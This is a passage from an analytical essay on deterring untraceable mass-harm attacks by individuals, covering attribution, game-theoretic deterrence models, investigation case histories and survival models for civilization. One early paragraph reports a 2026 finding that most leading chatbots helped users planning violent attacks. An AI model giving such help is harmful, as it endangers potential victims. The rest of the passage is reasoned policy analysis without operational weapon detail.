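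Amodei thinks this is too weak to rely on. Ideological terrorists can be very patient, as the hijackers of September 2001 were, and the motives of lone killers change. He notes that American murderers seem to follow fashions. Serial killers were common in the 1970s and 1980s and mass shootings in the 1990s and 2000s, although no new technology explains the change. If biological attacks became a fashion, one competent attacker would be enough to cause mass harm.

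The evidence on what attackers do with AI is still mixed. In several cases from 2025, investigators said that attackers or would-be attackers had consulted chatbots, mainly about explosives, though it is unclear whether they learned anything they couldn't have found elsewhere. A 2026 report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that eight in ten leading chatbots typically helped users who were planning violent attacks, and nine in ten did not reliably discourage them. But so far attackers seem to have used AI for familiar kinds of violence, as the objection would predict.

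The objection is stronger the longer an attack takes to prepare. Most impulsive people could not complete a weapon that needs months of work, even with expert help at every step, but they could complete one that takes an afternoon. Amodei thinks a biological attack is unlikely to happen as soon as large numbers of people are able to carry one out, but he considers the risk of a major attack serious over a few years and many millions of people.

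## Attacks that cannot be traced

Threats of retaliation can also fail against people who are sane, selfish and want to stay alive. Suppose a man will inherit a business if his cousin dies, and he can kill her without anyone ever tracing it to him. Her friends may be willing and able to retaliate, but they won't know who killed her, so the probability of retaliation, *R*, is zero. The attack is then worthwhile for him however small the gain and however severe the punishment would have been.

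In theory, deterrence can work even if attackers are rarely traced. If the punishment is 99 times the gain, finding and punishing one attacker in 50 would be enough. But the victim's friends also have to be fairly sure who did it in each case. A friend who is only 2 per cent sure that her neighbour did it will probably leave him alone, and if she doesn't, she will almost certainly punish an innocent man.

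### Nine suspects or eight billion

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much the number of suspects matters. Suppose that one of *N* equally likely suspects is guilty. A forensic test always flags the guilty person, but it also wrongly flags one innocent person in 10,000. The probability that a flagged suspect is guilty is

(1/*N*) ÷ [1/*N* + ((*N* − 1)/*N*) × 1/10,000] = 1 ÷ [1 + (*N* − 1)/10,000].

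| Suspects | Innocent people flagged, on average | Chance that a flagged suspect is guilty |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.0008 | 99.92% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 90.9% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 million | 100 | 1% |
| 8 billion | 800,000 | 0.0001% |

A positive test is close to proof when the only suspects are the nine nuclear states, but if anyone on Earth could have carried out the attack, the same test would flag about 800,000 innocent people along with the culprit.

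Detectives narrow down the eight billion possible suspects by asking who was nearby, who knew the victim, who bought the materials and who had the skill. Suppose each of these clues rules out 99 per cent of innocent people, independently of the others. Three clues would leave about 8,000 innocent suspects, and a person the test then flags would have a 56 per cent probability of being guilty. A fourth clue would raise this to 99 per cent.

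Real clues overlap, so they narrow the pool more slowly than this. For example, people with laboratory skills are also the people who buy laboratory equipment. If everybody has the weapon, investigators can't rule anyone out by asking who had access to it. If it also works from a distance, knowing who was nearby helps them much less.

### Retaliating on doubtful evidence

An attacker who knows that the evidence will be doubtful can take advantage of that doubt. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models this with one defender and *n* potential attackers. At most one attacker, picked at random, gets an opportunity to strike. The defender then sees a noisy signal, which may show nothing unusual or may point to one of the potential attackers, rightly or wrongly. Based on that signal, the defender decides whether to retaliate and against whom.

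The defender can make three kinds of mistake, and Baliga and colleagues give real examples from computer security. She may miss an attack. The Stuxnet worm disrupted Iran's nuclear centrifuges for more than a year while Iranian engineers blamed faulty parts and incompetence, among other things. She may see an attack where there was none, as the Democratic National Committee did in 2018 when it reported an apparent Russian break-in that turned out to be a test by hackers working for the party's Michigan branch. Or she may blame the wrong party. In 1998, three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel broke into US Department of Defense computers. The department initially blamed Iraq, and the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to come from.

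Retaliating against the guilty party is worth *y* to the defender, and retaliating against an innocent party is worth *y* − 1, which is a loss. She therefore retaliates when the probability that a suspect is guilty exceeds 1 − *y*. If *y* is 0.25, she has to be more than 75 per cent sure.

An attacker gains *x* from attacking and loses 1 if the defender retaliates against him. He attacks when

*x* > (chance of retaliation if he attacks) − (chance of retaliation if he doesn't).

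The subtraction accounts for retaliation that sometimes hits innocent people. Someone who expects to be punished whatever he does has no reason to hold back from attacking, so a defender who retaliates at random deters nobody.

In this model, one person's aggression can embolden others. Suppose Jane and Ivo are the only suspects, and an attack leaves a trail that points to the right one 80 per cent of the time. The defender retaliates only when at least 75 per cent sure who attacked. If the two attack equally often, a trail that points to Jane is right 80 per cent of the time, so the defender retaliates. Now suppose Ivo starts attacking twice as often. For every 10 attacks by Jane there are 20 by Ivo, and on average 8 of hers and 4 of his point to her, so a trail that points to Jane is right only two thirds of the time. The defender is no longer sure enough to retaliate against Jane, so she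 can attack more safely, although nothing about her or the forensics has changed.

The process doesn't escalate without limit, because Jane becomes more suspect as she attacks more. Baliga and colleagues prove that the model always has exactly one equilibrium. They also show that an attacker who can imitate others should imitate somebody aggressive and easy to identify. According to American officials, Russian military intelligence did something like this when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics through North Korean internet addresses.

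### When better evidence makes things worse

Better detection and attribution mostly strengthen deterrence. In the model, fewer false alarms always help, and so does detecting more attacks if the defender can identify the culprits as reliably as before. But two kinds of improvement can weaken deterrence.

Suppose North Korea is the only suspect, and American networks show suspicious traffic from its servers after three quarters of its attacks and a quarter of the time when it has not attacked. The United States must be 50 per cent sure of an attack before it retaliates, and North Korea's payoff from an attack is one third. In equilibrium, North Korea attacks at a quarter of its opportunities.

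The Americans then discover a snippet of code that only North Korea uses and that they can find after a quarter of its attacks. Finding the snippet makes them certain that North Korea attacked. But when they see suspicious traffic without it, they are less sure than before, because a real attack might have contained it. At the old rate of attack, the probability that such traffic is hostile falls from 50 to 40 per cent, and the Americans stop retaliating against it. North Korea would then be punished for only a quarter of its attacks, which is not enough to outweigh a gain of a third. It therefore attacks more often, until such traffic is again likely enough to be hostile to provoke some retaliation. In the new equilibrium, it attacks at a third of its opportunities.

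The other danger is detecting attacks without being able to tell who made them. In a hypothetical example, Iran misses a third of Israeli attacks. It then learns to detect them all, but the newly detected ones look like Saudi attacks. Iran can no longer be 75 per cent sure that an apparently Saudi attack is Saudi, so it stops retaliating against Saudi Arabia, which then attacks more. Some of the additional Saudi attacks look Israeli, so Iran also becomes less sure that apparently Israeli attacks are Israeli. In the end Iran never retaliates, and Israel and Saudi Arabia attack whenever they can.

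A defender can do better by committing in advance to retaliate more than she will want to at the time. All the attackers then attack less often. But she shouldn't promise to retaliate more after every signal, because when attacks are less frequent, very ambiguous signals are more likely to be false alarms. *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (2019), a plain-language article by the same three authors, recommends aggressive retaliation when the origin of an attack is clear and forbearance when it isn't.

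### From a few suspects to a crowd

Much of this still applies when the attackers are private individuals. Evidence is doubtful, decent people dislike punishing the innocent, and most attackers want to avoid punishment, though some don't care if they are caught. People can still hide behind each other, but a single aggressor gives the others much less cover. If one of a million equally suspect people becomes ten times as aggressive, the other 999,999 look almost as guilty as before. Only a wave of attacks by many people would give the rest much cover.

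Other assumptions in the model apply poorly to individuals. The defender knows who the potential attackers are and roughly how aggressive each is likely to be. A government can estimate this for Russia and China, but nobody can for eight billion strangers. In the model, the defender also benefits from retaliating against the right attacker. A murdered person gains nothing from retaliation, and a stranger who could avenge the murder may prefer not to get involved.

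*First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) studies a different problem from untraceable attacks, but it also doesn't assume a complete list of players. An agent has found one other agent and must strike it, collaborate with it or do neither. Agents it hasn't noticed may attack the first agent, help it or strike the one it has found. Without further assumptions, the choice that would be best if no unseen agent acted is sure to remain best only if the first agent thinks the chance of their acting is below some threshold, which is always less than 50 per cent. In an example with a known aggressor, the threshold for striking is about 45 per cent over two later steps and 4 per cent over two hundred. Someone who retaliates among many armed strangers faces a similar uncertainty, because even if she has identified the attacker correctly, she can't know who will respond on his behalf.

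### How long three attackers stayed hidden

Theodore Kaczynski's first bomb injured a security guard at Northwestern University on 25 May 1978, according to Time's *The Unabomber* (2013), and the FBI arrested him on 3 April 1996, almost 18 years later. In between, he killed three people and injured about two dozen. According to the FBI's *The Unabomber* (2008), forensic work was of little use, even though the task force grew to more than 150 full-time staff. Kaczynski built his bombs from scrap and picked his victims at random from library research, so neither the parts nor the targets led back to him. The FBI might never have found him if he had not sent the authorities a 35,000-word essay in 1995. Two newspapers published it, and his brother came forward because he suspected Kaczynski had written it.

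The anthrax letters of September and October 2001 killed five people and made 17 others ill. According to the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), investigators spent seven years and more than 600,000 hours on the case and examined over 1,000 possible suspects. One was Steven Hatfill, a former researcher at the army's biodefence laboratory. The FBI's interest in him became public in 2002, but he was innocent. By 2007 genetic tests had led investigators to a single flask of spores that Bruce Ivins kept at the same laboratory. Few people had access to it, and Hatfill was not one of them. Ivins killed himself in July 2008 while prosecutors were preparing to charge him, so no court tested the evidence.

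Some of that evidence was weaker than it sounded. The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) found that the science alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. The FBI had looked for four genetic mutations in 1,059 samples from various laboratories. Eight samples had all four, and seven of those came from the army laboratory. But that laboratory had supplied almost two thirds of the samples with clear results, and an appendix, *Committee Evaluation of Statistical Analysis Report*, calculates that it would have supplied at least seven of the eight by chance about one time in seven. Of 30 samples tested from Ivins's own flask, only 16 were positive for all four mutations. The test therefore missed its own presumed source nearly half the time, unlike the imaginary test in the Bayes example, which never misses the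 guilty person. No one could calculate a valid false-match rate either, because the samples were not a random selection and laboratories had passed material to each other.

Investigators do better when the attacker is a large organization. The NotPetya malware hit Ukraine on 27 June 2017 and then spread out of control to dozens of unrelated companies around the world, according to The Maritime Executive's *Six Russian GRU Agents Indicted in Connection With NotPetya Attack*. The British and American governments publicly blamed Russia in February 2018, but criminal charges took until October 2020, when an American grand jury indicted six Russian military intelligence officers. The Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) puts the losses of just three victims at nearly $1 billion. All six officers lived in Russia, which doesn't extradite its citizens, so identifying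 them has not put them in prison.

These delays matter more when the weapon is worse. Kaczynski had time to plant or mail sixteen bombs. Someone with as much time and a weapon that could destroy a city might use it sixteen times, and each attack could kill some of the people looking for him. Better methods have shortened some investigations, but investigations still rely on working laboratories, police forces and newspapers, and on relatives who are alive to come forward.

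### Why sponsors of terrorism seldom stay hidden

The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press are much more optimistic about attribution. In *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* (Lieber and Press, 2013), they ask whether a government could give a bomb to terrorists and stay anonymous. Nobody has data on nuclear terrorism, so they studied a decade of conventional terrorist attacks. In *The Sham of All Fears* (2013), their summary of the article, they report that investigators traced about three quarters of the attacks that killed 100 people or more, and 36 of the 37 attacks that killed at least ten people on the soil of the United States or a major ally.

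*States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, a policy brief for Harvard's Belfer Center, argues that once a terrorist group has been identified, tracing it to its sponsor should be easy, because most groups have only one or two. A government would entrust a nuclear bomb only to a group it had worked with for years, and that relationship would point to the government. By the brief's count, Pakistan was the only sponsor of terrorism that had nuclear weapons or enough material to make one. The brief also argues that the debate has paid too much attention to the chemistry of bomb debris, and it credits past successes to phone intercepts, informants, routine police work and tips from allies.

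This is a strong argument about governments. Thirty-seven attacks is a small sample, but even a pessimistic estimate puts the true attribution rate at about 86 per cent, far more than it takes to deter a ruler who stands to lose his country. Leah (2013), in *Article Review 25*, also finds the argument persuasive, but notes that it assumes the material comes from a state and not from an individual such as A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani scientist who sold nuclear technology. She gives an attribution rate of only 40 to 45 per cent for terrorist attacks of all sizes. Even that rate would deter an ordinary selfish person if the punishment were more than one and a half times the gain.

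Someone who acts alone lacks most of what makes groups traceable. He has no sponsor and no accomplices he might phone or who might betray him, and he may never mention his plans to anyone. Many terrorist groups also want people to know what they stand for, whereas a man who kills his cousin for a business wants nobody to suspect him.

High attribution rates also depend on large attacks being rare. Press explains that powerful countries devote vast resources to finding out who was responsible. If six billion adults attacked as often as airline pilots appear to have crashed their planes on purpose, there would be at least 3,000 attacks a year. Investigating each as thoroughly as the anthrax letters would take 1.8 billion hours a year, the full-time work of about a million investigators. The world could perhaps afford to employ that many, but they would need to be trained first.

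### Punishing the attacker and punishing his neighbours

If investigators find the right person, a court can imprison him without harming his neighbours. Retaliation in kind would kill them too, unless the weapon kills only one person at a time. If he destroyed one city and lives in another, destroying his city in return would kill perhaps a million people who had nothing to do with the attack. If he lives among his victims, the only targets left may be the survivors.

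Legal punishment also has limits as a deterrent. Courts need strong evidence, so they let some guilty people go. They can't punish someone who has killed a million people much more severely than someone who has killed two, so the threat does little to discourage a murderer from choosing a bigger weapon. Baliga and colleagues find that giving the defender a more destructive means of retaliation always strengthens deterrence in their model, while adding a milder one can weaken it, because a defender who is unsure who attacked may use it instead of a harsher one. But the only harm from retaliation that the model counts is hitting the wrong suspect, so it omits the million neighbours who would die even if the defender identified the attacker correctly.

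Some people therefore propose threatening whatever the attacker cares about or depends on. A man who expects to die may still dread what would happen to his children. But threatening his family doesn't solve the problem of anonymity, because nobody can punish the family of an unidentified attacker.

Threatening a larger group is different, because investigators may be able to trace an attack to a town or a country without knowing who in it was responsible. The threat would also give everyone there a reason to watch each other. In 2006 the French president, Jacques Chirac, warned leaders who used terrorist methods against France to expect a firm response that might not be conventional. Leah recalls that the political scientist Graham Allison asked whether leaders would guard their nuclear weapons better if they expected to answer for stolen ones. They probably would, but *Uncertain Justice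 for Nuclear Terror* (2007) judges it uncertain whether anonymous attacks can be deterred in this way and advises the United States to keep its threats ambiguous.

A reader of Lieber and Press's summary asked whether a government could escape punishment by blaming a few rogue officers. He noted that the United States had done little to punish Pakistan, although he thought part of its security apparatus had sheltered Osama bin Laden. Press replied that no sane leader would risk his country by relying on the mercy of enemies who had just lost a city. His reply is convincing when a government has a stock of bombs to guard, but no government can guard a weapon that every citizen can make at home.

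Collective punishment also works less well as the group grows. Suppose a town will suffer the same punishment whether one resident attacks or several do, and each resident has a one in ten thousand chance of attacking in a given year. In a town of 10,000, a resident who holds back has only a 37 per cent chance of escaping punishment that year. In a town of 100,000, the chance is about 0.005 per cent. In the larger town, his restraint makes almost no difference to whether the town is punished, so the threat gives him almost no reason to hold back.

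An enemy of the town who can plant a false trail can also get somebody else to destroy the town, so the threat may cause the kind of attack it was supposed to prevent.

The Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 forbids punishing the civilians it protects for offences they did not personally commit. A defender of threatening collective punishment could reply that a threat that works never has to be carried out. Robert Martin's essay in Richter, Suzanne and Martin's *Mutually Assured Destruction*, a 2002 set of three short philosophical pieces, describes this as a paradox of nuclear deterrence, in which it can seem right to build a machine that would do something monstrous, because building it makes the monstrous act unlikely. But among billions of people, some will attack whatever anyone threatens, so the threatener will regularly have to choose between killing innocent people and admitting to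 a bluff. Holding a government responsible for its own negligence, such as leaving plutonium in a badly guarded shed, is easier to defend, because the government could have acted otherwise and its victims can demand compensation or impose sanctions without killing anyone.

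## How the risk grows with the number of people who hold the capability

How long a civilization survives once individuals can cause mass harm depends on how many people have that capability and how likely each of them is to use it. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2019) presents the simplest model of this. Sotos wanted to estimate how long a civilization can keep sending signals into space, which is a term in the Drake equation for the number of civilizations we might hear from. He worried that biotechnology may give thousands or millions of people a destructive power that only a few had before.

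### From two holders to eight billion

Suppose *E* people can each end civilization, and each has the same probability *P* of doing so in any given year, on purpose or by accident. One holder gets through the year harmlessly with probability 1 − *P*. If the holders act independently, all of them do so with probability (1 − *P*)^*E*, and civilization survives for *y* years with probability

(1 − *P*)^(*Ey*).

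The median survival time is the value of *y* that makes this one half, which is ln 2 ÷ (−*E* ln(1 − *P*)). When *P* is small, −ln(1 − *P*) is almost exactly *P*, so

median survival ≈ 0.7/(*EP*) years.

The mean is longer, just under 1/(*EP*). Only the product of *E* and *P* matters, so doubling the number of holders has the same effect as doubling the danger each one poses.

If two leaders each have a one in a thousand chance of ending civilization in a year, the median time until civilization ends is about 350 years. With 180,000 such people, it is about 34 hours. The table shows what happens when each person's chance is far lower, and how low it would have to be for civilization to have an even chance of lasting a century.

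| Holders | Median survival if *P* is one in a million | *P* needed for a median of 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 350,000 years | 1 in 290 |
| 9 | 77,000 years | 1 in 1,300 |
| 180,000 | 3.9 years | 1 in 26 million |
| 8 billion | 46 minutes | 1 in 1.2 trillion |

The last figure is about 9 in 10 trillion. A person with that yearly chance of using the weapon would take, on average, more than 80 times the age of the universe to use it.

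The 180,000 figure is Sotos's proxy for the number of specialists who might come to hold such a power through biotechnology, based on data from PubMed, an index of biomedical papers. The proxy is rough, since publishing research is far easier than ending civilization, which may well be beyond anyone today. It also leaves out capable people who don't publish, and it would be much too low if better tools made the specialists' skills unnecessary. Using this estimate of *E*, Sotos found a median survival time of decades to centuries, even for optimistic values of *P*. With 180,000 holders, the formula gives a median of 39 years if *P* is one in ten million, and 385 years if it is one in a hundred million.

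Natural disasters are a much smaller threat than this. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used our species' 200,000 years of survival to estimate that the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. For 180,000 holders to add no more risk than that, each would need a *P* below 1 in 2.5 billion. The comparison is loose, because civilization could end without everyone dying. The same method can't be used to estimate the risk from new weapons, because nobody had them during those 200,000 years.

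### Other civilizations

Sotos also offers his model as an answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no other civilizations in a universe that seems to have room for many. If the yearly risk is constant, half of civilizations are gone after one median lifetime and three quarters after two. After 80, only about one in 10^24 remains. He thinks this could be the "Great Filter", the economist Robin Hanson's name for whatever step stops nearly all life from spreading visibly through space. *When Communication Enables Catastrophe* considers nuclear war as a possible Great Filter.

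*Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* (Cooper, 2013) presents an earlier and bleaker version of the idea. It argues that every community that reaches its space-faring age will almost immediately use its computers to work out its own genetic chemistry, and that some individual will then design a germ that kills everybody.

How long a civilization lasts depends on how often people release such germs and how often a release destroys it. If there were 1,000 releases a year and every one were fatal, the civilization would last under nine hours on average. To last 8,000 years on average, it would have to survive about eight million releases before one destroyed it. An estimate of how many people would try is therefore of little use without an estimate of how often they would succeed. A thousand releases a year would also far exceed anything in the human record so far. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective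 Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) collects estimates of 0.35 to 3.5 biological crimes and terrorist incidents a year, many of them hoaxes or threats.

### What deterrence can remove

*P* lumps together very different events. It helps to split it into four parts:

*P* = *d* + *t* + *u* + *a*

Here *d* is use by people whom the existing threat of retaliation could stop, *t* is use by people who would be deterred if they didn't expect to go untraced, *u* is use by undeterrable actors, and *a* is accident. (Adding them up is accurate enough when all four are small.)

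With 180,000 holders and a *P* of one in a million, the median wait is 3.9 years. If something stopped 99 per cent of these events, *P* would fall to one in a hundred million and the median would rise a hundredfold, to 385 years. That gain is the best reason to take deterrence seriously even if it sometimes fails. With eight billion holders, the same reduction would raise the median from 46 minutes to about three days.

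However, threats can't prevent 99 per cent of all catastrophes. Suppose that of every 100 catastrophes that would happen without threats, 95 belong to *d*, two to *t*, one to *u* and two to *a*. These shares are hypothetical and favour deterrence.

| What is prevented | Events left out of 100 | Median, 180,000 holders |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 3.9 years |
| 99 per cent of *d* | 5.95 | 65 years |
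| All of *d* | 5 | 77 years |
| All of *d* and all of *t* | 3 | 128 years |

Going from excellent deterrence to perfect deterrence adds only 12 years to the median. Perfect attribution adds another 51. After that, harsher or more certain punishment adds nothing, because the only remaining risks are suicidal people and accidents. Retaliation may make accidents more likely, since a weapon kept ready for revenge is easier to set off by mistake. If readiness doubled *a*, perfect deterrence of *d* would give a median of 55 years instead of 77.

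Growth in the number of holders can easily undo all this. Going from 180,000 holders to eight billion multiplies *E* by more than 44,000, so *P* would have to fall by the same factor to keep the median unchanged.

### One certain user among a million

Some people are more dangerous than others, although the model assumes that everyone is equally dangerous. Suppose a million people each have a one in a million chance of using the weapon this year. The chance that none of them does is (1 − 1/*E*)^*E*, or about 37 per cent. Now suppose instead that one of them certainly will use it and the other 999,999 never will. The average risk per person is the same, but civilization has no chance of surviving the year.

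For a given average, equal risks always give the best odds. With two holders whose chances are *p* and *q*, the probability that both hold back is

(1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 1 − (*p* + *q*) + *pq*.

If the sum *p* + *q* is fixed, the chance that neither person acts is largest when *p* and *q* are equal. But only the term *pq* changes, and it is tiny when both chances are tiny. If half of a thousand holders had double the average risk and the other half had none, the odds would hardly change. Inequality matters when a few people are close to certain to act. It also helps the authorities, because finding and disarming the one certain user would remove the whole danger, whereas disarming one of a million equally risky people would remove a millionth of it.

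The risk also depends on whether the danger comes from lasting traits or passing moods. In Sotos's model, each person has the same chance of attacking every year, regardless of what happened the year before. A million people with a one in a million chance each therefore have a 37 per cent chance of surviving one year and a 14 per cent chance of surviving two. Suppose instead that each person has a one in a million chance of being someone who will certainly attack in the first year, and that everyone else never will. The first year is just as dangerous, but if it passes without an attack, there was no such person, and no one will attack for as long as the same people hold the weapons. That group would soon change, because more than 100 million people reach adulthood every year, and at one in a million they would include about 100 new attackers. People also change, and someone who was harmless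 at 30 may become dangerous later, for example after a divorce.

### When nobody knows the risk

So far we have treated *P* as known, but nobody knows it to within a factor of a hundred. This uncertainty makes long survival more likely than it would be if *P* were known to equal its average value.

Suppose the yearly chance of catastrophe from all holders together is equally likely to be 2 per cent or zero, which averages 1 per cent. If the yearly chance were known to be 1 per cent, the chance of surviving 500 years would be 0.7 per cent. With the uncertainty, it is 50 per cent, because there is an even chance that the yearly risk is zero.

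A smoother version allows for every level of risk, with higher levels less likely. If the yearly risk follows an exponential distribution with mean *k*, the chance of surviving *t* years is 1/(1 + *kt*). *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* explains that Peter Sozou derived this formula while studying why people and animals value later rewards less. In his model, a reward may vanish before it arrives, at a rate that whoever is waiting doesn't know.

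| Years | Risk known to be 1% | Risk is 0% or 2% | Exponential spread, mean 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 57% | 50% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 50% | 17% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 50% | 9% |

In both uncertain cases the risk appears to fall over time, although nothing is getting safer. The dangerous cases end early, so those that last are increasingly the ones that were safe from the start. *A stochastic evolutionary model generating a mixture of exponential distributions* (2015) cites proofs that this apparent fall occurs whenever one mixes groups with different constant death rates. In the example with 0 or 2 per cent, someone who had survived for a century could be 88 per cent sure of living in the safe case.

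This is compatible with the result about the million holders, although the two seem to conflict. Variation made things worse there because the risk differed from person to person, so everyone's safety depended on the most dangerous holder. Here, people are unsure about a risk that applies to all of them, and that risk may turn out to be so low that even the most dangerous holder is harmless.

The point weakens Sotos's explanation of the empty sky much more than his warning about the coming century. His one in 10^24 assumes that every civilization faces about the same yearly risk. If the risks were spread exponentially, about one civilization in 81 would still exist after 80 median lifetimes. That is far too many survivors to explain why we see none, unless civilizations were rare to begin with. He could reply that no civilization with advanced biotechnology gets its risk anywhere near zero,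 so the survivors would keep dying out, but that claim needs its own evidence. His warning is less affected because not knowing the risk does not reduce it this year. The first row of the table is the same in every column.

### Copycats, newcomers and warnings

Holders don't act independently, because they read about each other's attacks. Suppose that after any attack, each holder has a one in a million chance of copying it. Among 180,000 holders, each attack inspires 0.18 more on average, so one original attack leads to about 1.2 in total, including itself and copies of copies. Among a million holders, each attack inspires one more on average, and the expected total has no limit. Among eight billion, each attack inspires 8,000. The same individual tendency to copy can therefore add few attacks in a small group and a ruinous number in a large one.

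This applies to weapons that destroy a city or less. If the first use kills everyone, nobody is left to copy it, though people could still copy a failed attempt.

Clustering can also make a dangerous world look calm. If attacks happen independently at an average of two a year, only about 14 per cent of years pass without one. If the same number come in bursts of four, about 61 per cent of years have no attacks, and the rest have at least four each.

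The number of holders is unlikely to stay constant. A world with an even chance of lasting 100 years at today's number would have an even chance of lasting only 36 years if the number grew by 5 per cent a year and each holder was as risky as before. That falls to 25 years at 10 per cent growth, and to about 10 years if the number doubles every two years. Newcomers might also be riskier than existing holders, since those who got the weapon when it was hard to make had to be patient and skilled.

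Any constant yearly risk, however small, eventually ends civilization, so lasting survival requires *EP* to keep shrinking. If the risk starts at 1 per cent a year and falls by 2 per cent of its value each year, the yearly risks add up to a finite total, and civilization has about a 60 per cent chance of never being destroyed this way.

Societies might reduce the risk by learning from experience, so it matters a great deal whether the early harms are small. Millett and Snyder-Beattie report 24 biological crimes between 1990 and 2015 and 42 incidents of biological terrorism between 1972 and 2014. The crimes killed one person in total, and only one of the terrorist incidents, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed anybody. Societies can study events like these and tighten their rules without having lost much.

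Suppose that each use of some weapon has a 1 per cent chance of ending civilization and otherwise does limited harm. If nobody learns anything, the chance of surviving 100 uses is 37 per cent. If people respond to each use by cutting by a tenth the chance that the next one ends civilization, the chance of surviving every future use is about 90 per cent. Such learning gives no protection against a weapon that works perfectly the first time. Would-be attackers can also learn from failures, and dozens of feeble attacks may make people complacent about a better-equipped one.

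### Keeping up the dikes

Much of the accidental risk comes down to care, such as whether people lock the weapon away and keep it in good order. The economist Jack Hirshleifer studied a problem of this kind in 1983. He imagined Anarchia, a low-lying island ringed by dikes, where each citizen decides how strong a dike to build on their own land. The sea comes in at the weakest point and floods everyone. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, writes the protection that everybody gets as

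*X* = min *x*ᵢ,

where *x*ᵢ is the contribution of person *i*. He called this a weakest-link good. In the opposite case, a best-shot good, only the largest contribution counts.

A citizen of Anarchia has no reason to build her dike higher than her lowest neighbour's, and good reason to match it up to the height she would choose for herself. Any shared height is therefore an equilibrium, from no dikes at all up to the height that suits the least willing citizen. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* shows that if everyone finds care equally burdensome and benefits equally from it, the number of people makes no difference, and the best equilibrium is also the best outcome for society. If the burden differs between people, a larger group is likely to include someone who finds care more burdensome, and everyone's safety falls to the level that this person chooses.

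A simple case illustrates how quickly the risk grows. Suppose safety is worth 1 to each person, effort *x* makes the system hold with probability 1 − e^(−*x*), and each unit of effort costs *c*. A person alone would choose enough effort to make the system hold with probability 1 − *c*. If costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the highest cost among *n* people averages *n*/(*n* + 1), so the system holds with an average probability of 1/(*n* + 1). That is a third for two people, a tenth for nine and a hundredth for 99.

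Even people with identical incentives can fail to coordinate, because they don't trust each other. Weber's *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* gathers experiments in which each player picks an effort level from 1 to 7. In his version, everyone earns 90 cents if all pick 7 and 30 cents if all pick 1, but a player who picks 7 when someone else picks 1 loses 30 cents. By the fifth round, everyone picked 7 in 86 per cent of pairs, 18 per cent of groups of three and no groups of six. In every group of eight or more, at least one player picked 1.

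Weber then started with two players and added others a few at a time, up to 12. When the newcomers could see how the group had done so far, several groups kept their effort above the minimum, and some kept it at 7, but every group sank to 1 when the newcomers could not see this. The spread of dangerous technology might therefore go better if it is slow and each new holder learns the habits of the careful people who already have it. However, these were groups of at most 12 students playing for cents, so the results may not hold for eight billion people.

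None of this is deterrence, because nobody on Anarchia wants a flood and so there is nobody to threaten. The natural remedy is to help the citizen who can't afford a decent dike. The law can also help. Varian finds that a negligence rule, which makes people pay only if they fell short of a set standard, can produce the right amount of care in the weakest-link case, while making them pay for every failure doesn't generally do so. But a negligence rule works only if the courts survive the accident, and it does nothing about a citizen who breaches his own dike on purpose.

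On Hirshleifer's scale, restraint is a weakest-link good, because one person can spoil it for everybody, while punishing an attacker is closer to a best-shot good, because one avenger may be enough. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) predicted that people would leave the work to others least in the weakest-link case and most in the best-shot case. Their experiments, in which players moved in turn, strongly confirmed this. If this carries over, people may look after their own weapons fairly well but still hope that somebody else will punish an attacker.

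### Well-meaning people who get it wrong

A holder can also do terrible harm while trying to help. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the example of 20 countries that could each cool the planet by releasing particles into the air. Nineteen decide that this would do more harm than good, but the twentieth disagrees and goes ahead, cooling the planet for everyone.

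In their model, *N* people each want to act only if the act would benefit everyone. Each estimates its value with some random error. If the act is in fact harmful, and each person has a probability *p* of wrongly judging it beneficial, the probability that somebody does it is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

This is Sotos's formula with honest mistakes in place of malice. Suppose the action's true value is −1 and people's errors in estimating it follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each person then has about a 16 per cent chance of wrongly judging the action beneficial. The chance that at least one person acts is about 50 per cent with four people and 97 per cent with 20. The group does harm even though no one is selfish and their judgements aren't biased on average, because the most optimistic person decides for everybody. Thomas Austin may be a real example. In 1859 he released a dozen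 or two rabbits in Australia, which many others could have done but hadn't. He reportedly thought a few could do little harm.

Threats of punishment work badly on someone who believes that an act will save millions of lives, because he counts those lives as part of the gain and may accept prison or death in exchange. In that respect he resembles the undeterrable actor who wants everyone dead. But he would stop if he learned that he was mistaken, so argument and evidence can dissuade him.

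Bostrom and colleagues think a person who could act alone should treat disagreement from others who could also act as a warning. They propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become more reluctant to act, by enough to cancel the group's bias. They might hold a vote or defer to existing laws. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would remove the bias if everyone followed it. They might also demand stronger evidence before acting. In one version of the model, where the act is as likely to be good as bad, two people should each act only if they estimate its value at 0.54 or more, and four people only at 1 or more.

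One objection to deferring to the majority is that a lot of progress has come from people who ignored it. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Daniel Ellsberg, the strategist who devised the critical-risk measure and later leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the papers would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues answer that successful rebels may be easier to remember than failed ones, and that the vote could include outsiders. This answer isn't wholly convincing for ordinary dissent, but the case for conformity is much stronger for weapons that could end civilization, because nobody could correct the mistake afterwards.

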